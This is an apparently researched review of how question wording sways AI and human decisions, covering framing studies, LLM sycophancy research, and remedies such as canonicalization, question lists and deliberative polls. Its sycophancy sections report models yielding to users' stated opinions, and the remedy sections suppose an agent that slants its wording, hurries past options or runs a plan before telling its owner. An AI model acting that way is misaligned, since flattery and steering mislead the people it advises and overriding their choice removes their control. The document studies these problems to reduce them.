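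Only a small part of the result comes from models giving different answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues reworded 32 of the scenarios more conversationally and ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when the wordings were opposite. The rates for individual models were less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of these conversational pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0%, which reverses their order in the table.

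It is sometimes reasonable for an AI to respond to the wording, since a person who mentions the chance of failure may be hinting at doubts. Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation in advice may be justified when a question gives little information about the person's preferences. But the person may also have copied the number from a bank's leaflet or a doctor's letter, in which case the wording reflects the choices of whoever wrote that document.

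### Putting every probability in one form

The remedy in Zhang and colleagues' study, probability canonicalization, puts the probability into a standard form before the model sees it. In an assistant, it could work like this:

1. The application finds the probability in the person's message, such as a 40% chance that the startup investment will not turn out well.
2. It subtracts that number from 100% to get the chance of the opposite outcome, here 60%.
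3. It replaces the person's sentence with a fixed one that gives both numbers, such as "The chance of a positive outcome is 60%, and the chance of no positive outcome is 40%."
4. It sends the question to the model with everything else as the person wrote it.

If the person had mentioned the 60% chance of success instead, step 3 would have produced the same sentence.

On the 32 conversational scenarios, this cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. Zhang and colleagues also told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the question used positive or negative terms, but that reduced the share only to 22.8%.

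Canonicalization succeeds almost automatically, because once both versions contain the same sentence, the model has no difference in wording to respond to. The remaining 6.7% is about what repeated runs of a single prompt produce. The instruction was at a disadvantage because the model still saw the original wording. Canonicalization also did better than complete descriptions do with people, because the verbs in DeKay's experiment still differed between the two wordings, whereas a canonical form makes the verbs the same as well as the numbers.

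Consistent advice can still be bad advice, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The fixed sentence always puts the good outcome first, which might bias every answer slightly towards "yes". Subtraction also works only when the person gives a number and there are just two outcomes, so it fails for "a decent chance" or for a repair that might recover all, some or none of the records.

### Reading more before choosing

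Canonicalization adds one number to a question. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether more general information about the options would also reduce the effect of wording. Each of their four scenarios put 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of equipment in a storm, or hectares in a wildfire. A safe option kept a third of them for certain, and a gamble kept either all or none. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, or had none, depending on the condition. Each card had one line about each option, on a matter such as cost, timing or the worst case.

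The table shows the framing gap for the safe option, in percentage points. Every topic appeared in both wordings.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With two cards, the gap was smaller than with none in all six models. Between two and four cards, it kept shrinking in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. Both increases were too large to attribute to chance, and GPT-4o-mini's gap was wider with four cards than with none.

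The drop between no cards and two probably overstates the benefit of information. Models without cards answered immediately, while the others first picked their cards in a separate turn, and this difference in format may have affected their choices. Most of the details the cards added also counted against the gamble, which took effect later or had worse side effects. With cards, the models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under the gain wording, so the gap could close only if they also chose it under the loss wording. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from steering every answer towards the safe option.

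That explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o-mini. When the card limit rose from two to four, the model could read more arguments against the gamble, but its share of safe choices under the loss wording fell from 60% to 34%. Chandramouli and Gernand did not establish why.

In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from a single description, in which 400 people in the outbreak "will die for certain". With cards, the two models chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs with that description, and in at least 96.7% of runs with any other. The scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which may appear many times in the models' training data. The explicit mention of deaths could also be responsible. Either way, a developer who tests a model only on this problem may misjudge how it handles other questions.

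The experiment also included 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards in each of the four original scenarios. When they had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions under the gain wording and 49% under the loss wording, a gap of 19 points before rounding. The gap was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four.

These figures might suggest that reading cards cured the students of framing, but the design can't show that:

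- The students decided how many cards to open. Those who opened more may have been more careful or more interested, and less affected by wording to begin with.
- Everyone saw the outbreak and the fund first, always as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, always as losses. A difference between the wordings could therefore come from the topics or from fatigue. The students opened all four cards in 54% of the gain decisions but only 34% of the loss decisions.
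- The estimates for students who opened more cards are imprecise. After two or three cards, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between −18 and 12 points.

To find out whether information reduces framing in people, researchers would have to assign both the number of cards and the wording at random.

### A steady choice with a moving probability

Some AI models make decisions without writing any advice. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, picks an option from a list and returns a probability for each one, and other software acts on the result. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev 1.13.0 the classic framing problem in both wordings, listing the sure option first half of the time and the gamble first the other half.

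The wording hardly changed Jev's choices. Jev picked the sure option in all 500 runs with the gain wording and in 485 of 500 with the loss wording, and all 15 exceptions came when the gamble was listed first. But the loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 32 points when the sure option was listed first and by 36 points when the gamble was.

In an edited version of the problem, the effect reversed. The loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 14 points when the sure option came first and by 7 when the gamble came first. Jev chose the sure option all 1,000 times. One familiar scenario and one edited one are too few to show which pattern is typical of Jev.

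The hidden movement matters when software uses a cutoff. For a choice between two options, Jev calculates its confidence as

2*p* − 1

where *p* is the probability of the option it picked. In the original problem, average confidence fell from about 90% under the gain wording to between 16% and 25% under the loss wording, which means that *p* fell from about 95% to about 60%. Suppose an application carries out Jev's choice if *p* is at least 80% and asks the owner otherwise. It would usually act alone after the gain wording and ask after the loss wording, even though Jev picked the same option both times. The wording of a message could therefore determine whether the owner gets a say.

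The order of the options had a larger effect on Jev's choices in a different task, where one program eliminated a risk completely and another prevented more harm overall. Jev chose the program that prevented more harm in 99.6% of runs when that program was listed second, but in only 65.6% when it was listed first. Being listed first on a ballot usually helps a candidate or makes no difference, but here it made the program less likely to be chosen, so a developer cannot assume that order will affect a model's choices the way it affects voters'.

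### Whether reasoning models resist the frame

Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answered directly, but cited evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are largely insensitive to framing. That evidence comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which tested 20 models and 360 people on choices between risky options. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made nearly the same choices whichever option came first, and Ge and colleagues also scored them as consistent between gains and losses. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on both tests. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

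The result for order is good evidence, but the one for gains and losses doesn't measure a framing effect, because the two versions describe different outcomes. In one gain problem, a model chose between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain $3,500. In the loss version, it chose between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. The gamble wins or loses $4,000 on average, so someone who goes by averages should take it in the first problem and accept the certain loss in the second. Ge and colleagues counted a model as consistent if it switched in this way. Their result shows that the reasoning models calculated reliably, but not how they would respond to the same outcome described in different words.

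When Zhang and colleagues changed only the wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both reasoning models, each gave different recommendations in about a third of matched sets. This is probably because the startup question gives a probability but no amount that the investor could win. The model cannot calculate an average payoff and has to make a judgment, which leaves more room for the wording to matter. Most requests for advice also require judgment, so a reasoning model's good record with gambles is weak evidence that its advice will be unaffected by framing.

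### Asking a question instead of stating a belief

People also influence an AI's advice by revealing what they think. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favor the user's view, for example by agreeing too readily or flattering the user. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether sycophancy depends on how a person phrases a message. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no settled answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, including plain claims, beliefs ("I believe...") and convictions ("I am convinced..."). Some statements were negated, and some referred to "the user" instead of "I".

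GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 messages. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies from 0 to 15 for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on that scale. Among the statements, plain claims drew the least sycophancy and convictions the most. Statements worded with "I believe" drew more than those worded with "the user believes". GPT-4o was clearly the most sycophantic model, and GPT-5 the least.

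Dubois and colleagues then had a model rewrite statements as questions. "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" became "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" In the one-step version, the model wrote the question at the start of its reply and then answered it. In the two-step version, one model wrote the question and another answered it. The table gives estimates from their statistical model. Lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

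| Treatment of a statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answered as written | 1.13 |
| Answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Rewritten and answered by the same model | 0.16 |
| Rewritten by a separate model | −0.55 |

As with canonicalization, changing the input worked better than telling the model to resist it, but part of the advantage comes from how the test works. The graders scored replies for excessive agreement and reluctance to disagree. A bare question contains no opinion to agree with, so replies to it should score low even if their advice is no better. The questions had no correct answers, so the test couldn't show whether the advice improved. The scores also depended heavily on the grader, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently giving higher scores than GPT-5.

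Rewriting can also lose something the person meant to say. "I'm convinced plan A is safe, because I tested the disk this morning" expresses a conviction, but it also contains a fact the model should take into account. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a person intended, especially in sensitive areas such as mental health. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, adds that some conversations call for some validation or emotional support. It also gives users the simpler advice to ask "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true". But "Is plan A the safer repair?" still directs attention to one plan, as slanted search terms do.

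### A question mark is not enough

The Institute's three models are no longer the newest, and a larger study shows why its results may not apply to newer ones. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take.

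Models agreed that Luna was the better choice more often when asked "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" than when asked "Is Luna the better choice?", by an average of 24 points. Of the 106 models, 105 showed a difference in this direction. Both messages end in a question, so a rewriting step would have to delete the stated preference as well as phrase the message as a question to remove this influence.

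When asked "Luna is the better choice, right?", older models tended to agree slightly more than with the plain question, by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, though neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Newer models agreed less, by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 30 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 19 for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A developer who relied on results from the older models would have predicted the wrong direction for the newer ones. The average effect of "right?" across all the models almost vanished when the plain question included both cat names. Parikh could not tell a "no" from a refusal to answer, so a fall in agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a model disagreed with the user.

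A model's sycophancy also depends on the kind of pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models whether the actions in 240 short moral stories were wrong or acceptable, then replied to each judgment with one scripted line. The figures below show how much more often, in percentage points, a model changed its verdict with the line than without it.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
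|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not give way on these stories. Among the other models, those most easily moved by a stated opinion were among the least moved by a mild challenge, so a single sycophancy score would obscure the difference. Pressure also had much more effect when a model's own answers had been split. A stated opinion shifted those verdicts by about 40 points more than verdicts the model had given every time. A model's answers could easily be split on the choice between plans A and B, which has no correct answer and the same average result either way.

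### Who does the rewriting

Both kinds of rewriting give another party some control over the owner's question. Ordinary software can complete a probability by subtraction. Turning a statement into a question requires deciding what to keep, and if the advising agent makes that decision, it regains some of the control over wording that the owner had taken away. A separate model could do the rewriting, and the application could show the owner the new question before anyone answers it.

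An application can also keep the owner's wording and test whether it affects the advice. It can send the original question to one copy of the model and the opposite wording to another, without giving either copy the other's version. If one copy recommends plan B and the other is uncertain, the owner should see both answers, because a single recommendation would hide how much the advice depended on the phrasing.

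## Question lists, jurors' questions and citizens' panels

An owner may never ask about the old backup because nobody has mentioned it, and testing both wordings of a question does not solve that problem. Patients, jurors and members of citizens' panels also may not know what to ask, and they must reach decisions with the help of people who know far more than they do. Hospitals, courts and pollsters have developed ways to help them.

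Such help could lead people to ask more questions, understand more, or depend less on how their advisers describe things. Researchers have often measured question-asking and sometimes understanding, but none of the studies described here measured dependence on advisers' descriptions.

### A sheet of questions for the oncologist

Tracy, Ayre and colleagues (2022), in *Question prompt lists and endorsement of question-asking*, interviewed 31 Australians about how they get health information. One of them said, "I don't know how to ask things, so I don't." One remedy is a question prompt list, a sheet of questions that patients take to the doctor. They tick the ones they want to ask and add their own.

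Brown, Butow and colleagues (1999), in *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation*, tested a list of 17 questions, from "What kind of cancer do/did I have?" to a question about support services. They based it on 20 taped consultations and the advice of four experts. Sixty patients in Sydney, all seeing one of two oncologists for the first time, had an ordinary consultation, one with the list, or one with the list and coaching. The coaching was a session in which a psychologist discussed what makes it hard to question a doctor and had the patient rehearse. The doctor went through the list with every patient who had one.

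Patients in ordinary consultations asked a median of 8.5 questions, compared with 15 for those given the list and 13 for those given the list and coaching, so coaching showed no added benefit. The increase over ordinary consultations was barely statistically significant when the two list groups were combined (*p* = 0.043). With only 20 patients in each group and very wide variation between patients, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from coaching. The researchers also suggest that patients with a list may already have been asking everything they wanted to. The trial detected no differences in satisfaction or anxiety, and it did not test what patients understood.

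### When the doctor goes through the list

The doctors in that trial always discussed the list, so nobody could tell how much of the effect came from the list itself. *Promoting patient participation and shortening cancer consultations* (Brown, Butow and colleagues, 2001) tested the list with and without the doctor's discussion, in 318 consultations with nine oncologists. Half of the patients received the 17 questions shortly beforehand. The researchers also randomly assigned the doctors to be proactive or passive. Proactive doctors told patients with a list that asking questions was important and then went through every item. Passive doctors consulted as usual and did not know who had a list.

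| | No list | List, passive doctor | List, proactive doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 158 | 79 | 81 |
| Questions asked, average | 11.1 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Questions about prognosis, average | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Length of consultation, minutes | 32.1 | 34.4 | 28.5 |
| Anxiety just afterwards, median (20 to 80) | 32 | 37 | 31 |
| Information recalled within ten days | – | 44% | 52% |

This larger trial found no increase in the number of questions patients asked, but the list seems to have changed what they asked about. Of those who had the list, 48% asked at least one question about prognosis, compared with 39% of the others. The difference fell just short of significance once the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics (*p* = 0.058). A single question can matter because doctors often avoid raising prognosis at a first consultation.

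The doctor's endorsement made more difference than the list did. Patients whose doctor ignored the list were more anxious afterwards than patients whose doctor went through it or patients without a list, but the difference had gone a week later. Patients whose doctor went through the list remembered more than those whose doctor ignored it, but patients without a list did not differ significantly from either group in recall. The trial therefore does not show that an endorsed list improves recall over an ordinary consultation.

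The reduction in consultation length is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers assigned nine doctors to the two styles, not 318 patients. The radiation oncologists' consultations averaged 23 minutes and the medical oncologists' averaged 39, so in a group of four or five doctors, replacing one medical oncologist with a radiation oncologist would shorten the average by three or four minutes.

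Later trials leave the effects of question lists uncertain. *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials with 2,678 patients and found that lists increased the number of questions patients asked by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is roughly one extra question per consultation, if the number varies between patients as much as it did in the early Sydney research. But removing any one of six of the trials changed the conclusion. The increase was clearer when patients or doctors also received instructions about the list. Lists had no significant effect on the length of consultations and raised anxiety slightly, but both results depended on one or two trials.

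There is even less evidence on understanding. *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, a set of Italian guidelines (Caminiti, Diodati and colleagues, 2021), summarizes an earlier review in which four trials measured recall. Two of them found that recall improved when the doctor had endorsed the question list. The guidelines nevertheless recommend giving patients a list at their first visits and having the oncologist encourage its use, which is reasonable because a list costs almost nothing.

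Recall would not reveal a framing effect anyway. A patient can correctly remember that 90 of 100 people survive an operation and still have chosen it because the doctor said "90 survive" instead of "10 die". To measure the effect, a trial would have to vary the doctor's wording as well as the list, and neither Sydney trial did.

### Who writes the list

A patient who uses a question list chooses among questions someone else wrote, so the list's writer gains some of the power over the agenda that the doctor gives up. The 17-question list includes "What treatment will I need?" but nothing about alternatives or what would happen without treatment. A patient who asked every question on it could leave without learning that there was a choice to make.

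Clayton, Butow and colleagues (2003), in *Asking questions can help*, show how much the choice of writers matters. They were preparing a list for palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in people with incurable illness, and they consulted 19 patients, 24 carers and 22 health professionals. Patients and carers raised several matters that no professional mentioned:

- what to do if they were unhappy with their care
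- whether they could get a second opinion
- what the care would cost
- how to get disabled parking, which some had learned about only after struggling to reach appointments.

Professionals in turn suggested questions about sexuality, body image and spiritual matters, which no patient or carer had brought up. Patients may not have cared about these topics, or may have found them hard to mention. Some professionals also feared that questions about dying would be too confronting. When 23 patients tested the list, they suggested removing only one question, "How can you make sure that I have died?" The finished list had 112 questions.

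For the shop's application, this is a reason to consult both engineers and owners who have been through a disk failure. An engineer might not think to ask whether the shop has to tell customers that their records are gone.

A much shorter list may suit an agent better. Shepherd, Barratt and colleagues (2015), in *Can consumers learn to ask three questions to improve shared decision making?*, encouraged patients to ask three questions in any consultation. In short, these are:

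1. What are my options?
2. What good or harm could each option do?
3. What are the chances of each outcome in my case?

The last includes "What will happen if I do nothing?" In an earlier controlled trial, actors posing as patients asked doctors the three questions, and the doctors gave more information about options, benefits and harms. Because the patients were actors, the trial could not show whether real patients would have understood that information. In the later study, 121 patients at a family planning clinic watched a four-minute video about the questions. Afterwards, 69% said they had asked at least one of them and 29% said they had asked all three. The study had no comparison group, and some patients said they would normally have asked something similar.

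These three questions cover more of what an agent might leave out than the 17 do. The first asks for every option, and the second asks for gains and losses together, as a complete description would. If the agent's answer leaves out the backup, someone can find the omission in the system's records, but the agent still chooses how to word its answer.

Justin, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Communication Dynamics Between Patients and Healthcare Providers in Oncology*, warn that a question list can confine patients to questions that don't meet their needs, and say that encouraging patients to prepare their own seems more effective. They base this judgement on very few studies, and people's unaided questions can lean towards what they already believe. In one line of research they describe, coaching made patients more active, but the patients tended to ask about the topics the coaching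 had covered.

The adviser also influences who asks questions. *Consultations about randomised controlled trials are shorter and less in-depth* examines how staff recruited patients for medical trials. Recruiters paused throughout the conversation to invite questions from socially advantaged patients, and sometimes suggested a question. With disadvantaged patients, they tended to wait until the end or just before the consent form. An agent could likewise invite questions about plan B and hurry past plan A. This is harder to do if the application shows the same list of questions before every decision of a given kind and the agent has to answer every item the owner ticks.

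### What jurors ask and what judges refuse

Jurors hear from opposing advocates, but in many courts they can only listen. Arizona has let jurors ask witnesses questions since the 1990s. A juror writes the question down, and the judge discusses it with the lawyers where the jury can't hear. The judge then decides whether the witness will answer it.

The psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod tested jurors' questions in real trials by having judges decide at random whether to allow them. Their larger experiment, reported in *Juror Notetaking and Question Asking During Trials* (1994), covered 75 civil and 85 criminal trials across the United States. Jurors who could ask questions felt they understood the evidence better. Heuer and Penrod found no clear sign that the questions helped juries get to the truth, and no detectable effect on verdicts. Feeling better informed is weak evidence of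 understanding, since a persuasive but misleading answer could produce the same feeling.

Shari Diamond and colleagues filmed the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona. *Juror Questions During Trial* (2006) reports that the jurors submitted more than 800 questions and judges allowed about three-quarters of them. Jurors mostly wanted to clarify what a witness had said or to check one account against another, and they had many questions for expert witnesses. All 50 juries could ask questions, so the study cannot show whether asking them changed any verdict.

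Judges refused questions about matters that the law keeps from juries, such as whether a party had insurance. The rule is sensible, because a jury might award more money if it knew that an insurer would pay. But the Arizona recordings showed that many juries discussed insurance anyway.

Neither project tested whether asking questions made jurors less susceptible to a lawyer's choice of words. It might, but only if jurors notice the loaded words. A juror who notices that a lawyer said a car "flew" through a junction, for example, can ask how fast it was going.

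The Arizona procedure at least has the questions screened by someone who is not arguing for either side. An agent that rejected its owner's questions as irrelevant or already answered would be acting as both advocate and judge. If some questions need filtering, for instance because an answer would expose another customer's data, the application can apply a fixed rule and tell the owner which question it refused and why.

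### Questions for opposing experts

Citizens' panels add the problem of scale, because hundreds of people may want to question the same few experts. The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) outlines the method, and Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe the Stanford platform that has run it online for more than 30,000 people. A typical poll goes like this:

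1. Organizers survey a random sample of the public.
2. Participants receive briefing materials that set out the arguments on each side.
3. They discuss the proposals in groups of about 8 to 15.
4. Each group writes questions for the experts. In the online polls that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines, participants draft, edit and rank them once they have discussed every item on the agenda.
5. A panel of experts who disagree with each other answers some of the questions in front of everyone.
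6. Organizers repeat the survey.

Participants who write their questions after a discussion can learn from each other what to ask. For example, a member whose shop once lost its data could prompt a question about backups that nobody else would have thought of. Having opposing experts also prevents any single adviser from controlling the wording of the answers.

The organizers keep a good deal of influence over the discussion because they choose the proposals and approve the arguments that participants see. The Stanford platform privately encourages quiet participants to speak, and it can suggest whichever approved arguments the group has discussed least. Gelauff and colleagues present this as a way to keep the discussion balanced, and it probably does so among the approved arguments, but it doesn't introduce any that the organizers left out.

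According to Gelauff and colleagues, participants in Deliberative Polls often learn more about the issues and change their views. Those changes follow the whole process of reading, discussion and questioning, so they don't show what the questioning contributes. Nesta, a British research foundation, isolated the effect of the questioning in 36 workshops on the use of AI in public services, reported in *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered*. Nesta randomly assigned 280 participants to the workshops, half of which included a session where people could question an independent expert.

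Attitudes shifted by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale with or without the session, and people rated the quality of the discussion equally highly in both cases. The most likely explanation is that the workshops' videos had already answered many of the questions, because Nesta had researched what participants would want to know. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. It did not measure whether people were better informed, and it used one expert instead of a panel with opposing views, so it provides only limited evidence about Deliberative Polls.

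### Which questions reach the panel

A panel has time for only a few questions, and a moderator usually picks them. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) checked how well the chosen questions represent the participants. They used a standard called justified representation. If *n* people take part and the panel can answer *k* questions, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with a shared concern should find it among the questions asked. With 200 participants and 10 questions, a group of 20 would be large enough.

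To measure how close a selection comes to this standard, De and colleagues look for the largest group that one omitted question would have served better. Every member of the group must have written a question closer in meaning to the omitted one than any member's question is to anything the panel was asked. If that group has *c* members, the score is

α = *c* × *k* / *n*

A score below 1 meets the standard. If the largest neglected group in the example has 12 people, the score is 12 × 10 / 200, or 0.6. If it has 30, the score is 1.5, so the selection leaves out a group that deserved a question.

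In past polls on democratic reform and generative AI, questions that an algorithm picked from those participants had written were generally more representative than the moderator's. Part of this advantage is automatic, because De and colleagues designed the algorithm to maximize its score on this measure. A moderator might reasonably have preferred a clearer question, or one the experts could answer. The score also depends on a software estimate of how similar two questions are, and on the assumption that the one question each person submitted fully states what that person cares about.

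De and colleagues also had language models write new questions that summarized the participants' own. These sometimes scored better than the best selection of original questions and sometimes worse. The score does not capture one advantage of the originals, which is that participants control the wording. A model that merges "How many jobs will this destroy?" and "Will this create work for my children?" has to choose a wording for both, so the AI regains control over the framing. De and colleagues mention trust and transparency as further reasons to use people's own words. If the application for a shop's board had to combine the members' questions, it could show each summary next to the questions it replaces.

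Even a perfectly representative set of questions does not change the final survey, which the organizers write. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants in a Deliberative Poll choose from a restricted set of options fixed in advance. A group could question the experts at length about a backup and then get a survey that offers only plans A and B.

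None of these studies measured whether questioning the experts reduces framing effects. Deliberative Polls would suit a test of this because they already survey participants before and after deliberation. Organizers could word both surveys in terms of gains for half of the participants and losses for the other half, then check whether the gap between the two halves' answers had narrowed by the second survey. Leaving out the expert session for some groups, as Nesta did, would show whether the questions were responsible.

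### Assemblies that choose their own topics

A few citizens' assemblies also decide what to discuss. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community set up a permanent Citizens' Council in 2019. Its 24 members are drawn by lot from people who have served on earlier assemblies. They choose the topic for each new assembly, which consists of other randomly selected residents. The parliament, the government and ordinary citizens can propose topics, but a citizen's proposal needs 100 supporters. The first topic was how to improve conditions in nursing care for staff and patients.

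This arrangement addresses who decides whether to ask a question at all, which question lists and expert panels do not. Some outside influence remains because officials help run the process and the assembly still depends on experts to explain the topic. A list of chosen topics also cannot show whether members would have reached different conclusions if the experts had described the same facts in different words.

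A shop owner can set a standing agenda too by listing in the application the events the agent must always raise, such as any disk error or any action that could delete customer records. The agent would still write the report, but it could no longer treat the failing disk as routine maintenance, run plan B and mention it only afterwards.

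## Warnings, written reasons and forced pauses

A standing agenda can make the agent report the failing disk, but the owner still reads the agent's description of it. Some remedies don't change that description but are meant to make the owner think harder, through a warning, a request for written reasons, or a forced pause before the agent's advice appears. In the largest experiment on written reasons described here, giving reasons did not reduce framing effects. Forced pauses have made people less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice, but the experiments that showed this did not test questions worded as gains or losses.

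### Reasons written alongside the choice

If framing effects come from careless reading, having to give a reason should weaken them. Several studies in the 1990s seemed to show this, but LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, argue that the evidence was weaker than commonly believed. In a 1991 study by Miller and Fagley, several problems produced no framing effect even without reasons, so they could not show whether giving reasons removes one. Sieck and Yates (1997) made people think about a problem for 50 minutes before choosing and still found an 18-point gap between frames in the disease problem. Takemura found no framing effect in one study of people who gave reasons, but a 27-point gap in another.

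LeBoeuf and Shafir then ran a larger test with 365 Princeton students and seven framing problems. Half of the students had to "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice". Every student filled in a questionnaire on need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys hard thinking. All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble under the gain wording and 68% under the loss wording.

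Neither giving reasons nor a high need for cognition reliably narrowed the gaps between framings. LeBoeuf and Shafir ran 28 tests for interactions, 21 of which could have shown whether more thought changed the effect of the wording. Only one of those 21 was significant, about as many as chance would produce, and in that one more thought went with a larger effect. In the choice between surgery and radiation, the wording had a detectable effect only on students who gave reasons.

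Each combination of wording and instruction had only about 40 to 90 students, so for most of the problems the experiment could have missed a halving of the framing effect. The exception is a problem about whether poor families should get a larger tax allowance per child than rich ones. The wording had such a large effect there that halving it would have been obvious, and giving reasons made no detectable difference.

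A written reason can repeat the framing of the question. An owner who reads that plan A recovers 200 records might write "at least some customers are safe", and one who reads that it loses 400 might write "I can't accept losing that many". Each has given a sensible reason without noticing the other part of the outcome.

In a second experiment, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. Among those with a high need for cognition, 79% chose the same option both times, compared with 65% of the others. But the wording of the first version had affected the more thoughtful students as much as the others. As with asking in both orders, two matching answers from a thoughtful owner may therefore both reflect the wording that came first.

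### Advantages and disadvantages listed first

The Princeton students could choose an option and then find a reason for it. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, instead had people list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Their 102 students read three medical scenarios. Two of the three produced a framing effect without the lists, but neither of those two did with them.

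The lists may have left a large framing effect in place, and the study may have been too small to show it. If the students were evenly divided between the two wordings, with and without lists, each group had about 25 people. A gap of 25 points between groups that small could easily be mistaken for chance.

In *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, Woodhead (2006) used the same technique with 63 students and 61 people aged 65 to 98. Each participant chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer three times, with the figures in a different format each time. The control group answered questions about stress, gum disease and fitness, a task meant to match the effort of writing lists. The table shows the framing gap in percentage points (the percentage choosing surgery under survival wording minus the percentage under mortality wording).

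| Format of the figures | Younger, control | Younger, lists | Older, control | Older, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals | 38 | 22 | −1 | 45 |
| Separate figures for each interval | 38 | 17 | 43 | 40 |
| Life expectancy | 6 | 18 | 23 | 17 |

Woodhead concluded that the lists worked for younger adults and failed for older ones. Averaged over the three formats, the gap fell from 27 to 19 points among younger adults and rose from 22 to 34 among older ones. With about 15 people per wording, any single gap in the table could be wrong by 30 points or more, so the experiment can't establish either change. Woodhead counted the younger group as a success because its remaining gaps were not statistically significant, but two of them were about as large as gaps that bigger studies have easily detected.

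Older adults may also have put less effort into the exercise. When asked which information had mattered most to their decision, they gave an average of 1.4 reasons, while younger adults gave 3.3. But the number of relevant points people listed did not predict who changed treatments between formats, which was Woodhead's measure of susceptibility to framing. That measure is poor, since someone may switch because the format changed.

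By contrast, Kim, Goldstein and colleagues (2005), in *Framing effects in younger and older adults*, found that older adults were more susceptible to framing than younger adults under ordinary conditions, but not when they had to justify their choices.

### Thinking like a scientist

Thomas and Millar (2011), in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, tried to change how people reasoned without asking for written reasons. In each trial, people imagined receiving a sum of money and then chose between a sure gain or loss and a gamble with the same average result. In the first experiment, 120 younger and 120 older adults did a short extra task after every four trials, either multiplying amounts by probabilities or recalling the sums they had just received. In the second, 136 younger and 136 older adults were told at the start either to "think like a scientist" and use logic,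 or to think like a gambler and use their gut feelings.

The table shows how much more often people gambled under the loss wording than under the gain wording, in percentage points.

| Extra task or instruction | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the sums of money | 10 | 30 |
| Calculate with probabilities | 2 | 3 |
| Think like a gambler | 9 | 14 |
| Think like a scientist | 0 | −1 |

Both ways of encouraging analysis brought the gap close to zero and added little time. People averaged 23 seconds per decision with the calculations, compared with 20 with the memory task, and 22 seconds with the scientist instruction, compared with 17 with the gambler one.

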